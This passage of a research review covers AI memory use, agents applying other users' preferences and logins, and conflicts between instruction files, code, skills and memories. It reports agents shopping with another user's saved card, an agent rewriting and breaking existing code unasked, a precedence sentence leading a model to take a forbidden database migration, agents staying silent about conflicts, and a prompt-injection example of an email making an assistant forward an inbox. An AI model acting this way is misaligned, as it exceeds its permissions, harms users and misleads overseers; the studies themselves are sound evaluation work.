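| Only if it clearly improved the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The more readily a model used memory, the less people liked its answers. Under the instruction that called for an intermediate level of memory use, the preference depended on the model. People preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48.1% to 36.5%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it (59.5% to 30.7%).

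The researchers picked the 15 of each person's 100 questions where memory changed the answer most, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. On these questions, an assistant that stopped using memory would avoid many bad answers, but it would also lose the roughly two-fifths of answers that people preferred with memory.

AI judges were a poor substitute for asking people. On comparisons where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time. A company that relies on such a judge could conclude that its memory feature is improving answers when users prefer the answers without it.

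### Remedies and the preferences they suppress

The simplest remedy would be a filter that skips the memory search when a request needs nothing personal. It should work well for the HTTP question, but it can't solve the coffee problem, because the request is the same in both situations. When Lu, Wu and Zhang gave a classifier only the preference and the request, it approved the preference for both situations in 99.4% of pairs. A filter also needs information about the user's circumstances, which she may not mention until after the search.

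Another approach is to store the scope with the preference. If the developer's note said "no tests for throwaway scripts", an agent would have a good reason to ignore it on the orders page. HabitusMem records have a field for this, but the experiments with them didn't test it separately. Scope notes also work best for limits that someone can foresee, and nobody would think to add "unless her wristband is low on credit" to a note about coffee.

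Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, works out the scope of the user's preferences for each request. It lists several intentions she might have, each using her preferences differently. For each one, a model predicts how she would have worded the request, and the program ranks the intentions by how closely that wording matches what she typed. Someone who wanted rhythmic music to fall asleep to would probably have mentioned the rhythm, so that intention ranks poorly. The program also ranks the intentions by how plausible they are given the memories stored about her. It then adds the two ranks and picks the intention with the lowest total.

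The table shows what happened to wanted preferences when each remedy reduced unwanted ones.

| Remedy | Unwanted use of memory | Wanted use of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders, worked examples or one method of condensing memories (*OP-Bench*) | score improved by up to 20.0% | recall fell by up to 8.5% |
| Self-criticism or another method of condensing memories (*OP-Bench*) | score improved by up to 6.7% | recall stayed about the same |
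| Stricter instructions when choosing a reply (*PairPref*) | fell from 11.5% to 3.6% for Claude Opus 5 | fell for seven of eight models |
| RP-Reasoner | average severity of errors fell from 3.5 to 2.5 out of 5 | models ignored slightly more relevant preferences |

All the *OP-Bench* remedies act after retrieval, and none brought the score close to that of an assistant without memory. The recall figures probably don't accurately measure the real loss, because they come from questions about past conversations rather than tasks that depend on a preference.

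Instructions helped less when the model had to write. With the stricter prompt in *PairPref*, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both answers in 54.0% of pairs, down from 71.0%. The share of pairs with two good answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, but nearly three-quarters of the pairs still failed.

Instructions can also make models handle preferences worse. Feng and colleagues tried their methods on cases that a large commercial assistant had handled badly. With no special instructions, the models treated every preference correctly in 48% of the cases. A reminder to judge whether each memory applied lowered this to 13%, while RP-Reasoner raised it to 73%. Because the set contains only the assistant's past failures, it can't show how often RP-Reasoner would spoil an answer that was already good. On the harder benchmark cases with several preferences, RP-Reasoner got everything right only 24%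 of the time, up from about 1%.

The researchers behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used their participants' judgments to build a reward model, a program that scores answers and can guide a model's training. A language model first read examples of people's choices and proposed reasons for them, such as whether a memory was relevant or an answer assumed too much. For each pair of answers, the program turns these reasons into a list of scores x and calculates

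P(the person prefers the answer with memory) = σ(b + w · x),

where w contains the weight of each reason, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The program learns w and b from the judgments. For people whose judgments it hadn't seen, it predicted clear preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 and 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memory. People who repeated their own clear judgments three days later picked the same side 73.9% of the time, so there may not be much room for improvement.

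But the two largest weights showed that people preferred the answer with memory more often when it had more headings or was longer than the other one. Relevant memories and justified assumptions also counted in its favor, and unwarranted assumptions counted against it, but all three had smaller weights. An assistant trained on these scores might therefore learn to write longer answers with more headings before it learned to hold back memories. The researchers haven't trained one, so nobody knows whether it would hold back only the memories people dislike or the useful ones as well.

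## Experiments on preferences attributed to the wrong person

In the ten-module example, an agent counted colleagues' code as the user's own and inferred a preference she didn't hold. Agents can make the same mistake with memories and conversations. The risk depends on whether the people sharing an assistant all use one account, have separate accounts that draw on the same memories, or talk to it together in a group chat.

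### Several people behind one account

Families often share an account on a film service or online shop, so the recommender system has one history that mixes several people's tastes. The system can try to infer who is using the account now, perhaps from the time of day or the last few choices. It can also avoid having to identify the user by showing a list with something for everyone.

An agent booking one seat has to pick a single class, even if the account's history mixes two people's preferences. Suppose a father has used his account to book nine economy flights for his daughter and three business-class flights for himself. If the agent knows only that someone wants to fly to Madrid, economy is a sensible guess, but it will be wrong whenever the father is travelling. A longer history wouldn't help, because the agent already knows what each of them likes but doesn't know who is travelling.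 The passenger's name will usually show whose preferences apply to a flight, but a restaurant request may contain no such clue.

None of the experiments below tests whether a language-model assistant can work out who is asking when it is given a history from more than one person. Yoon and colleagues' travel benchmark excluded this case. Film services usually handle the problem by giving each person a separate profile, which works only if people remember to switch.

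### Sharing procedures but not preferences

Colleagues with separate accounts could benefit from pooling what their agents learn. If one agent works out how to change a booking on an awkward travel site, the others could reuse the steps. But the same record may also show that that agent's user likes aisle seats, which is no use to anyone else.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested ShareMem, a system that separates general procedures from personal preferences. A language model turns an agent's record of a task into a general procedure and replaces personal details with blanks. A procedure for ordering a drink might include a step for looking up the preferred temperature, but not the temperature itself. The model first updates the user's own collection of procedures, and only changes accepted there go to the shared collection. For each new task,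 the agent receives up to five procedures from either collection and up to ten preferences from its own user's private store. It can search that store again while it works.

The researchers compared ShareMem with a version called Share-all, which also shared preferences. Share-all kept at least seven of the ten places for the current user when enough entries were available. The remaining places could go to other people's preferences, which it labelled as such and described as weak hints. Under the prompt, agents placing orders were never to copy another user's exact values into an action, and agents writing code were not to let other users' rules override the current user's.

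The orders came from VitaBench 2.0, the set of 771 tasks described earlier. The coding tasks came from MemoryCode. In MemoryCode, each user states rules, such as a required ending for function names, over many sessions, and a program checks whether new code follows them. The table shows the percentage of orders completed, averaged over three attempts, and the coding score out of 100.

| What the agent could use | Orders: Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemma | Gemini | Coding: Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemma | Gemini |
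|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.0 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| The user's own preferences | 26.9 | 22.8 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 59.8 | 77.5 | 56.9 | 64.1 |
| The same, plus the user's own procedures | 26.9 | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 66.4 | 78.4 | 56.2 | 68.1 |
| The same, plus shared procedures (ShareMem) | 29.1 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 23.1 | 69.3 | 78.5 | 57.6 | 69.0 |
| The same, plus other users' preferences (Share-all) | 25.9 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 23.0 | 67.4 | 77.2 | 50.1 | 63.0 |

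The user's own preferences made by far the biggest difference. Adding shared procedures raised the score in all eight comparisons, but never by more than 2.9 points. Adding other people's preferences as well lowered it in all eight, by an average of 1.5 points on orders and 4.2 on coding. Some of these differences are tiny: Gemini's loss on orders amounts to about one task in 771. Share-all still beat the version with no sharing in three of the eight comparisons.

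The benefit of shared procedures also depends on what the user's agent already knows. In a test on recorded websites, sharing raised Qwen's success rate at individual steps by 4.1 points when the agent had no experience of the site. The gain fell to 1.3 points when the agent had experience of the site for about half the tasks, and to zero when it had experience for nearly all of them. A team whose members all do the same work may therefore gain little from sharing procedures.

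### Preferences copied despite a label

Hu, Zhao and colleagues then looked for cases in which Share-all agents had acted on someone else's preference. They started from failed tasks where the agent had seen at least one preference from another user. A language model searched these tasks for a specific value that came from another user, had no support in the current user's preferences, and caused the failure. The researchers counted a case only if the model confirmed it in all three checks.

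| Model | Failed orders with a copied preference | Failed coding tasks with a copied preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 38 of 1,557 (2.4%) | 16 of 1,227 (1.3%) |
| DeepSeek | 85 of 1,743 (4.9%) | 4 of 1,224 (0.3%) |
| Gemma | 21 of 1,785 (1.2%) | 131 of 1,226 (10.7%) |
| Gemini | 91 of 1,724 (5.3%) | 15 of 1,227 (1.2%) |
| All four | 235 of 6,809 (3.5%) | 166 of 4,904 (3.4%) |

In one confirmed case, a user asked for a particular milk tea without giving a temperature. Her stored preferences included extra ice, but another user had once ordered the same drink hot. The agent ordered it hot and told her this was her own earlier preference. In another case, the agent bought a business-class ticket to Seoul for a user who was supposed to get economy, because a different user flew business class. A coding agent followed another user's rule and put "chx" in a function's name, when the current user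 wanted names ending in "_y".

The true rates could be higher, because the first search may have missed cases and nobody checked how many. Gemma's coding figure rises from 10.7% to 17.1% if only two of the three confirmations are required. Copying can't explain all of Share-all's losses. Gemini's coding score was six points lower with Share-all than with ShareMem, but the audit found copied rules in only 1.2% of its failures. Other people's preferences may also have lowered scores by taking up places that the user's own preferences could have filled.

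Reserving places for the current user's preferences limited this problem. When the researchers instead ranked everyone's preferences together by similarity to the task, the current user's entries dropped from at least seven to fewer than two, on average, and scores fell. Someone else's preference about milk tea can easily be more similar to a request for milk tea than the user's own general liking for ice.

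### Logins with and without an owner's name

No one in these cases was trying to mislead the agent. An earlier paper, *No Attacker Needed* (2026), reported that ordinary interactions can contaminate the information an agent keeps for several users. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further and traced such a mistake from the moment another person's information reaches the model to the actions the agent takes with it. They studied logins because the software can record whose account an agent enters.

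Their experiments used AppWorld, a simulated world with 99 invented users and apps for shopping, email and payments. The researchers put 763 past logins from all the users into one store. In their main set-up, the software retrieved five notes for each task, and these included another user's login for 84.7% of the required apps.

Agents rarely used those logins. A DeepSeek agent used them in none of 60 tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes were presented as facts about the current user. A system can therefore retrieve the wrong person's information nearly all the time and still do little damage, at least when the agent has several candidates and can look up the right password.

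The researchers then made misuse much more likely. In an accurate set of the user's logins, they replaced one with another user's valid login, so the agent's only login for that app belonged to the wrong person. They kept this login the same and varied the wording around it. Some versions presented it as a record from "my previous sessions", with permission to log in directly. Others described an earlier session in a sentence. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent acted in the other person's account.

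| How the memory presented the login | DeepSeek | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record without an owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| The same, plus a warning that some sessions were for other users | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
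| Sentence without an owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Sentence that names the owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in the names. When 60 more pairs of runs from an earlier set of tasks are included, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 of 305. Naming the owner also worked when the usernames were phone numbers, which give no hint of a person's name. In that test, DeepSeek and Sonnet each used the wrong login in 17 of 35 runs without the owner's name and in none with it.

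A name at the end of the record was much less effective than one at the front, especially for Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b. Moving it to the front reduced misuse to four runs for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet. A general instruction to use a login only if it belonged to the person asking was less effective than moving the name, lowering misuse from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

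These numbers come from a deliberately hard test. When the researchers put the user's own login back beside the other person's, misuse almost disappeared. The unlabelled records were also worded almost like instructions to log in, so an agent that used one was arguably just following instructions. When the memory contained only the user's own logins, the sentences that named the owner reduced the number of tasks agents completed by three to five per model, out of 35.

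In 29 runs, agents used another person's account and still passed AppWorld's official check. In one of these runs, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with someone else's saved card and passed all nine tests, although the memory named the card's owner.

An owner's name helps only if it is correct and the agent knows who is asking. When So and colleagues wrote the current user's name beside the other person's login, misuse rose to 13 of 35 runs for DeepSeek and 19 for Sonnet, even in the sentence form that had worked well. When they removed the line that introduced the person asking, agents misused correctly named logins in 9 of 95 runs, compared with 1 of 390 when the line was present. Both problems could easily arise on a shared account, where the software may save everyone's details under one name.

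### Why labels did better with logins than with preferences

ShareMem found agents ignoring labels, while the login study found that a label prevented nearly all misuse. These results conflict less than they appear to, because only the login study compared behaviour with and without a label. Share-all always labelled other people's preferences, so the audit shows that some copying happens even with a label, but not how much more there would have been without one.

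The wording may matter as well. Share-all sorted preferences into the current user's and other users' instead of naming a person in each sentence. Some labels also failed in the login study, where Sonnet still used the wrong login in 28 of 35 runs when the owner's name came at the end of the record. Nobody has yet tried the most successful wording on preferences and measured how often agents copy them.

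Labels are probably also more effective for logins than for preferences because a login opens only one person's account, and in AppWorld the agent could always obtain the right password instead. A preference for hot tea can apply to anyone, and the Share-all prompt allowed agents to treat it as a hint about what people generally like. If the user hasn't mentioned a temperature and the agent hasn't found her note about ice, that hint may be the only evidence it has. The success with logins is a good reason to label preferences with their owners' names, but it doesn't show that misuse would fall from 92 cases to one.

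### One assistant in a group conversation

Many requests in a group chat depend on what other people said, so the assistant has to remember who wants what and what the group has decided.

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated workplace conversations in technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. Each question comes from a particular group member, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. For example, "token" may mean a piece of text to someone who works on language models and a login credential to someone who designs systems. The table shows accuracy on three of the benchmark's six kinds of question and on all six together. BM25 is a standard keyword search over the original messages.

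| Method | Decisions that changed | Terms that depend on the speaker | Questions about "I" or "my" | All six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 25% | 14% | 41% | 43% |
| Embedding search | 23% | 22% | 47% | 38% |
| Mem0 | 5% | 11% | 20% | 26% |
| A-MEM | 22% | 26% | 47% | 35% |
| HippoRAG | 27% | 30% | 43% | 40% |
| Hindsight | 18% | 38% | 41% | 46% |

Only Hindsight beat the keyword search overall. Yang, Lai and colleagues argue that most memory systems were built for one user, so they lose track of speakers when they condense a conversation into facts. A system that replaces an old statement with a newer one will go wrong if the two came from different people who disagree. The failure analysis is consistent with this explanation. Most errors occurred because the system hadn't found the message it needed, and fewer because the model misread a message it had.

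The low scores don't measure how often an assistant would make such errors in an ordinary office. The researchers kept only questions that a search-based assistant had already failed to answer, and they didn't count how many wrong answers gave another member's preference rather than giving an old date or leaving out a detail.

*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on 50 real Chinese group chats that included a working assistant, with 80,299 messages in all. In one chat, nine people planning a trip agree to leave on 1 May, then move the date to 30 April, and one of them says she would like a window seat. When someone later asks for a reminder about tickets and costs, a good reply uses the new date, counts all nine travellers and attributes the window-seat request to the right person.

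The benchmark has 1,374 questions about what people said and 1,021 requests for help, such as that reminder. An AI judge scores each reply to a request against a list of facts the reply should use and mistakes it should avoid. The mistakes, which the researchers drew from real users' complaints, include going against a member's wishes and relying on a decision the group has since changed.

Better recall didn't always lead to more useful help. With GPT-5.6-terra writing the replies, a memory system called EverMemOS recovered 62% of the required facts, compared with 57% when the model read the whole conversation. But on requests for help, EverMemOS scored 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the whole conversation. With the whole conversation, the score was 0.51 when a request depended on one fact and fell to 0.30 when it involved conflicting facts. Nearly all of the conflicting cases drew on at least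 two members, but the published scores don't separate attribution errors from other mistakes.

### Separate stores, names and speaker tracking

The surest way to keep another person's preferences out of an answer is not to retrieve them. Coding agents that save memories on each user's own machine already work this way, but they lose the benefit of shared experience. ShareMem and MIXUA both try to recover that benefit. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) tested the MIXUA system with five invented users and seven agents.

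MIXUA sets who may read each memory. A memory can be available to one user with one agent, to that user with any agent, to any user of one agent, or to everyone. The model that writes shared memories never receives material marked as personal. A separate model handles that material and can write only to the memory of the user it belongs to. In the test, users stated their preferences for a summary document, such as its filename and date format, only once, and the agents had to remember them in later rounds.

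| Memory | Tasks passed in the final round | Document preferences followed | Checks that found a preference in another user's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 11% | not applicable |
| Separate store for each user and agent | 78% | 80% | not applicable |
| One store for everyone, with personal material | 87% | 15% | 5.5% |
| MIXUA | 88% | 90% | 4.8% |
| MIXUA, with a regular review of all memories | 90% | 89% | 3.6% |

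The single store helped agents finish tasks but almost entirely failed to preserve individual preferences. The separate stores did the reverse, and MIXUA did well on both. MIXUA still put some preferences where other users' agents could read them, because a model decides where to store them and sometimes gets it wrong.

Wang, Unal and colleagues also deliberately gave agents another user's memories. The agents followed only about a quarter of the current user's document preferences, compared with 84–90% when they had the right memories from a reviewed store, but they passed just as many tasks. A company that measured only completed tasks would not notice that its agents were using the wrong person's preferences.

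Separate stores don't help within a group chat, where useful information comes from everyone, but the software can record who sent each message. The system in *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) records both who supplied a piece of information and whom it concerns. If Alice says she thinks Bob has agreed to something, the memory lists Alice as the source and Bob as the subject. The system also keeps every original message, so it can return to the exact words when a summary isn't enough.

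On *GroupMemBench*, this system answered 47.9% of questions correctly with DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 44.6% for keyword search. With GPT-5.6-luna, the system scored 42.7% and keyword search 46.2%. On two other group benchmarks, the system beat keyword search with both models, but on the one where a whole conversation fit into the model's input, reading everything worked as well or better. Tracking speakers seems worthwhile for conversations too long to read in full, but whether it beat keyword search depended on the model and the benchmark.

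Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested a related method on the real group chats. Before replying, the assistant worked out whom each remembered fact was about, where it applied and whether it was still current. This slightly raised the scores of three memory systems on requests for help, by 0.02 to 0.04. The researchers added all three checks at once, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from identifying the right person.

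All these remedies depend on correctly identifying who said something, usually from the account or the sender of the message. That information would be wrong for the warehouse colleague's comment about skipping failed orders, because the developer pasted it into her own conversation. Separate stores would save the comment in her store, and an automatic label would put her name on it. In the login study, the wrong name brought back much of the misuse that the right name had prevented. SpeakerMem-R1's two fields could record that she supplied the comment and that the opinion was his, but only if the model that writes the memory detects from her words that she is quoting someone else.

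## Experiments on conflicts between the request, files, memories and existing code

The instruction file calls for print(), but the shop's code uses a logging library. Product documentation doesn't specify how to resolve most such conflicts, so the outcome depends largely on how the model weighs its sources, which training partly determines.

### Training a model to rank its sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that language models often gave text from strangers the same priority as instructions from the application's developers. In their example, an email assistant opens a message containing an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox, and follows it. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output.

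The researchers trained the model on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to write the poem that the whole request would have produced. For incompatible instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They assumed that every instruction in a web page or other tool output was incompatible. This is a sensible precaution for web pages written by strangers, but an agent also receives a project's own code as tool output.

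Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put application developers between the system and the user, and wrote the rule as a formula. It starts from B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes down the ranks from system to developer, user and tool. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

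The model therefore keeps a lower-ranked instruction when it is compatible with everything above it, and drops it when it isn't.

This rule doesn't help much with the shop's conflicts. A series of logging calls contains no instruction, so it adds no set C, and nothing in the formula conflicts with the line about print(). The developer's request and her AGENTS.md file both have user rank, so when they conflict, no reply can satisfy both, and the formula, taken literally, would discard both instructions.

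To train GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-ranked instructions over lower-ranked ones, Guo and colleagues had another model write low-ranked messages designed to make it break a higher-ranked instruction. A Python program graded its replies. After training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It handled 95% of conflicts between developer and user messages correctly, up from 83%, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer messages. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

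Both training sets draw heavily on attacks, whereas the shop's file was written in good faith but is now out of date. More recent work has started to use harmless conflicts. For example, *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds training examples from pairs of ordinary text-processing instructions. Training has also covered few ranks of instructions; according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier published method used more than three or four.

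### Rules in five places

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) measured which of two conflicting instructions coding agents follow. They wrote four pairs of contradictory style rules and placed the two rules of each pair in different parts of the agent's input. They swapped the rules in half of the runs so that neither place benefited from having the easier rule. Nine models produced 916 runs, of which 889 had a clear outcome.

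| Where the rule was | Average rank (1 is highest) | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.22 | +0.57 |
| Project's instruction file | 2.22 | +0.65 |
| User's request | 2.22 | +0.60 |
| Description of a tool | 3.78 | −0.53 |
| Description of a skill | 4.56 | −1.29 |

A skill is a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task, which the agent software loads when the task comes up. The strengths come from a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of pairwise contests into scores. It puts the probability that source i prevails over source j at

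1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where s is the strength. An instruction file would prevail over a skill description 87% of the time, but over the user's request only 51% of the time. On these figures, a developer who asks for something her project's file forbids would get it about half the time, although the AGENTS.md format promises that her request comes first.

The request came last in the input but only tied for first place, which counts against the idea that models follow whatever they read most recently. However, only six of the nine models individually showed this exact ranking. The conflicts were also few and artificial, the models were already old when the study appeared, and the study left out existing code and stored memories.

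The study also introduces a way to check whether a rule changes what agents do or whether they would have done the same without it. If agents nearly always write tests, then seeing them write tests doesn't show that a rule asking for tests had any effect. Huang and colleagues reran tasks with the rule removed and recorded what nine models did by default. When at least five models agreed, the researchers could label the rule as matching or opposing the default. Many of the remaining labels came from earlier judgments, and some have no recorded origin.

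In a larger test without deliberate conflicts, 12 models followed 72% to 86% of all rules, but only 66% to 79% of the rules that opposed their defaults. Every model followed these rules less often than rules overall, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. The size of the gap is uncertain because an AI judge helped decide 87% of the verdicts, and a different judge agreed with only 62% of a small sample. The gap was 13 points among the verdicts that programs reached without an AI judge.

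### A file that contradicts the code

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, working tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Each feature involved four or five choices on which the file and the code disagreed, drawn from 16 kinds that included how to store money and how to signal errors. The requests didn't mention conventions. To account for defaults, Xu and Wu tested every convention in both directions. For example, in some projects the file asked for print() and the code used logging, and in others it was the reverse.

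Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, with GPT-6 Sol, attempted each project four times, twice with the project unchanged and twice with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file. The added instruction was to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, and to list the conflicts in the final reply. There were 320 runs in total, with 720 choices under each condition.

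Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. With it, 91.4% matched the code.

| | Claude Code | Claude Code, sentence added | Codex CLI | Codex CLI, sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict, of 80 | 79 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, of 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
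| Runs that passed all tests, of 80 | 80 | 80 | 63 | 80 |

Claude Code had noticed that the existing code conflicted with CLAUDE.md. In one reply, it listed four modules that "still use logging", along with other habits that went against CLAUDE.md, as if the modules needed correcting, and then followed the file. It followed CLAUDE.md less than half the time only for choices about money and configuration.

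Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict between AGENTS.md and the existing code, and in a quarter of its runs it changed the old code to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu later restored the original tests, they failed in 17 of these 20 runs. In one project, the agent replaced a defined list of column types with plain strings to follow AGENTS.md, and the tests could no longer load the list.

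Zhu and colleagues found that agents can imitate code very reliably when nothing contradicts it, so a failure to recognize the convention can't explain these results. Mohammadi and colleagues had also found that agents followed a written rule over contradictory code in every trial.

### Role, wording and position

Xu and Wu attribute the result to training that teaches models to prioritize instructions, such as the file, over tool output, such as the code. On this account, the added sentence works because it is also an instruction. Claude Code's emphatic preamble can't be the main cause, since Codex has none and followed the file even more often.

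The experiment is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the message's role. The file also came earlier in the input, and it was the only source that stated its convention in words, while the agent had to infer the code's convention from examples. A researcher could separate these influences by sending the same line once in a user message and once in tool output, or by writing the code's convention in a comment.

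Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, ran a test of the first kind, but without instruction files or code. They gave 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalize the fields in a reply. They kept the wording fixed and changed only which message each instruction appeared in and its position. Most models ran both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of 26 set-ups, which produced nearly 1.9 million replies.

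User messages had an advantage over tool output, but often a small one. Among replies that followed either the user's line or the tool's, Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the user's in 53% and Qwen3.5-2B with reasoning in 79%. Both are well below the file's 90.1% in Xu and Wu's study. The gap may exist because Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol had stronger training in the ranking. But Laddha and colleagues' tool results contained direct commands, whereas a logging call gives no command, so the file's explicit wording probably accounts for part of its success.

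Giving an instruction a higher rank didn't make it more likely to prevail either. In all 26 set-ups, on tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, a policy at the start of the system message (or in the developer message, for OpenAI's two models) prevailed less often than the same text in a labelled user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

Order mattered most when two conflicting lines were in the same message. In that case, the models followed the first line 72% to 95% of the time. Claude Code and Codex both put the user's personal file before the project's file in a single message. OpenAI says the later file overrides the earlier one, but the models in this study, including two from OpenAI, tended to follow the earlier line. It is unknown whether GPT-6 Sol does the same.

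### A file that is ahead of the code

In all of Xu and Wu's projects, the instruction file was the outdated source. Suppose instead that the shop decided this week to switch from print() to the logging library. Its AGENTS.md now requires the library in new code, but every existing module still calls print(). Because the file and the code disagree, the added sentence would make the agent write another module with print(), which someone would have to convert later.

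This situation isn't rare, because whenever a team changes a convention, its existing code doesn't yet follow the new one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a written rule got agents to use a response wrapper that none of the nearby code used. A team that relies on such rules would presumably lose much of that benefit if it added Xu and Wu's sentence. The agent would still report the mismatch, so an attentive developer could correct it.

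A more careful sentence could make an exception for files that document a change, or tell the agent to check the version history to see which convention is newer. Xu and Wu tested only one wording. Their results are good evidence that a single sentence can reverse the order of priority, but a team should give priority to the sources it keeps up to date.

### Memories against skill files

Stored memories can also contradict a team's written procedures. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested 52 such conflicts between a memory and a skill file. In one, the memory recorded that the user always deployed to an old server address, while the skill file required a new one. The user asked the agent only to start the deployment, and a program checked which address it used.

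Three open-weight models completed 1,383 runs. Each cell of the table lists how often the skill file prevailed over the memory under three conditions. In the first, the memory was closer to the request. In the second, the skill file was closer. In the third, the memory was closer again, but an added instruction said the skill file must take precedence.

| Kind of conflict | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
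|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as a server address | 52%, 69%, 41% | 81%, 90%, 87% | 88%, 97%, 100% |
| Format of the answer | 39%, 21%, 65% | 32%, 15%, 83% | 87%, 87%, 97% |
| Steps to follow | 48%, 76%, 36% | 84%, 91%, 92% | 94%, 100%, 100% |
| Permission to act | 77%, 95%, 92% | 97%, 97%, 97% | 28%, 23%, 90% |

Neither the skill file nor the memory consistently prevailed. The two Llama models usually followed the skill file on what to do, but more often followed the memory on how to present the answer. For facts and steps, all three models followed the skill file more often when it was closer to the request.

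The bottom right cell shows a risk of ranking one entire source above another. In the permission conflicts, the memory forbade an action, such as migrating a database without approval, and the skill file required it. GPT-OSS usually obeyed the prohibition. Adding one general sentence about precedence, which didn't mention safety or permissions, made it take the forbidden action in 90% of runs. A company that added this sentence to resolve conflicts over server addresses could accidentally remove its users' safeguards.

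Pandey found that the models also disclosed nothing about the conflict in 89% of runs, and nearly all the responses that used a tool contained no text. The test was a single exchange, so an agent that writes a final report after its work, as Claude Code does, has a better chance to mention the problem. Still, Laddha and colleagues found signs of a conflict warning in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting lines. Claude Code's 79 reports in 80 runs may therefore reflect that product's behavior more than that of agents in general.

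These results come from small or older models and from scenarios that one person wrote and reviewed. Pandey also argues that neither skill files nor memories should always take priority. An agent that always followed skill files couldn't adapt to a user's legitimate exceptions, while one that always followed memories would keep using a deprecated server because the user once did.

### A request against a memory

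When the current request explicitly contradicts a stored preference, an assistant should presumably follow the request. In *Beyond Preference Following*, Ji, Sun and Lu (2026) tested whether writing assistants do this. They wrote 64 rewriting tasks and paired each with four stored preferences, only one of which directly contradicted a requirement of the task. For example, a user might generally prefer conversational writing but ask for a formal version of a particular text.

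When a preference in the profile contradicted the request, GPT-5.6-luna never broke the request's requirement to follow that preference instead, as far as the AI judge could confirm. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 9.9% of its answers (consistent with 19 out of 192). Explicit requests therefore prevailed in most cases, though an error rate of about one in ten would be annoying in daily use.

The assistants had more trouble when the preference competed with a goal that the request only suggested. In one task, the user asks for a notice that a workshop has moved and suggests opening with the new room and time. Her stored preference is to explain the reason for a move first. An assistant can include every required fact and follow the preference, but readers then have to read about the floor repairs that caused the move before they learn where to go. GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek satisfied both the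 requirements and the preference in about 67% of such cases. Ji and colleagues found that assistants that satisfied both more often could also lose more quality, compared with answers written without a profile.

The *PairPref* experiments by Lu and colleagues show the same weakness more clearly, because the request never contradicted the remembered preference, which was unsuitable only because of the circumstances. Assistants are much better at following a request that overrules a memory than at recognizing from the circumstances that the memory shouldn't be applied.

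The arrangement of text can matter even when the contradiction is explicit. In Laddha and colleagues' study, when a user's instruction and a saved note conflicted within the same message, the first line prevailed in 72% to 95% of cases. When they were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. Software that puts retrieved memories before the user's words in one message could therefore give old preferences an unintended advantage.

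### Two ways to resolve the CSV request

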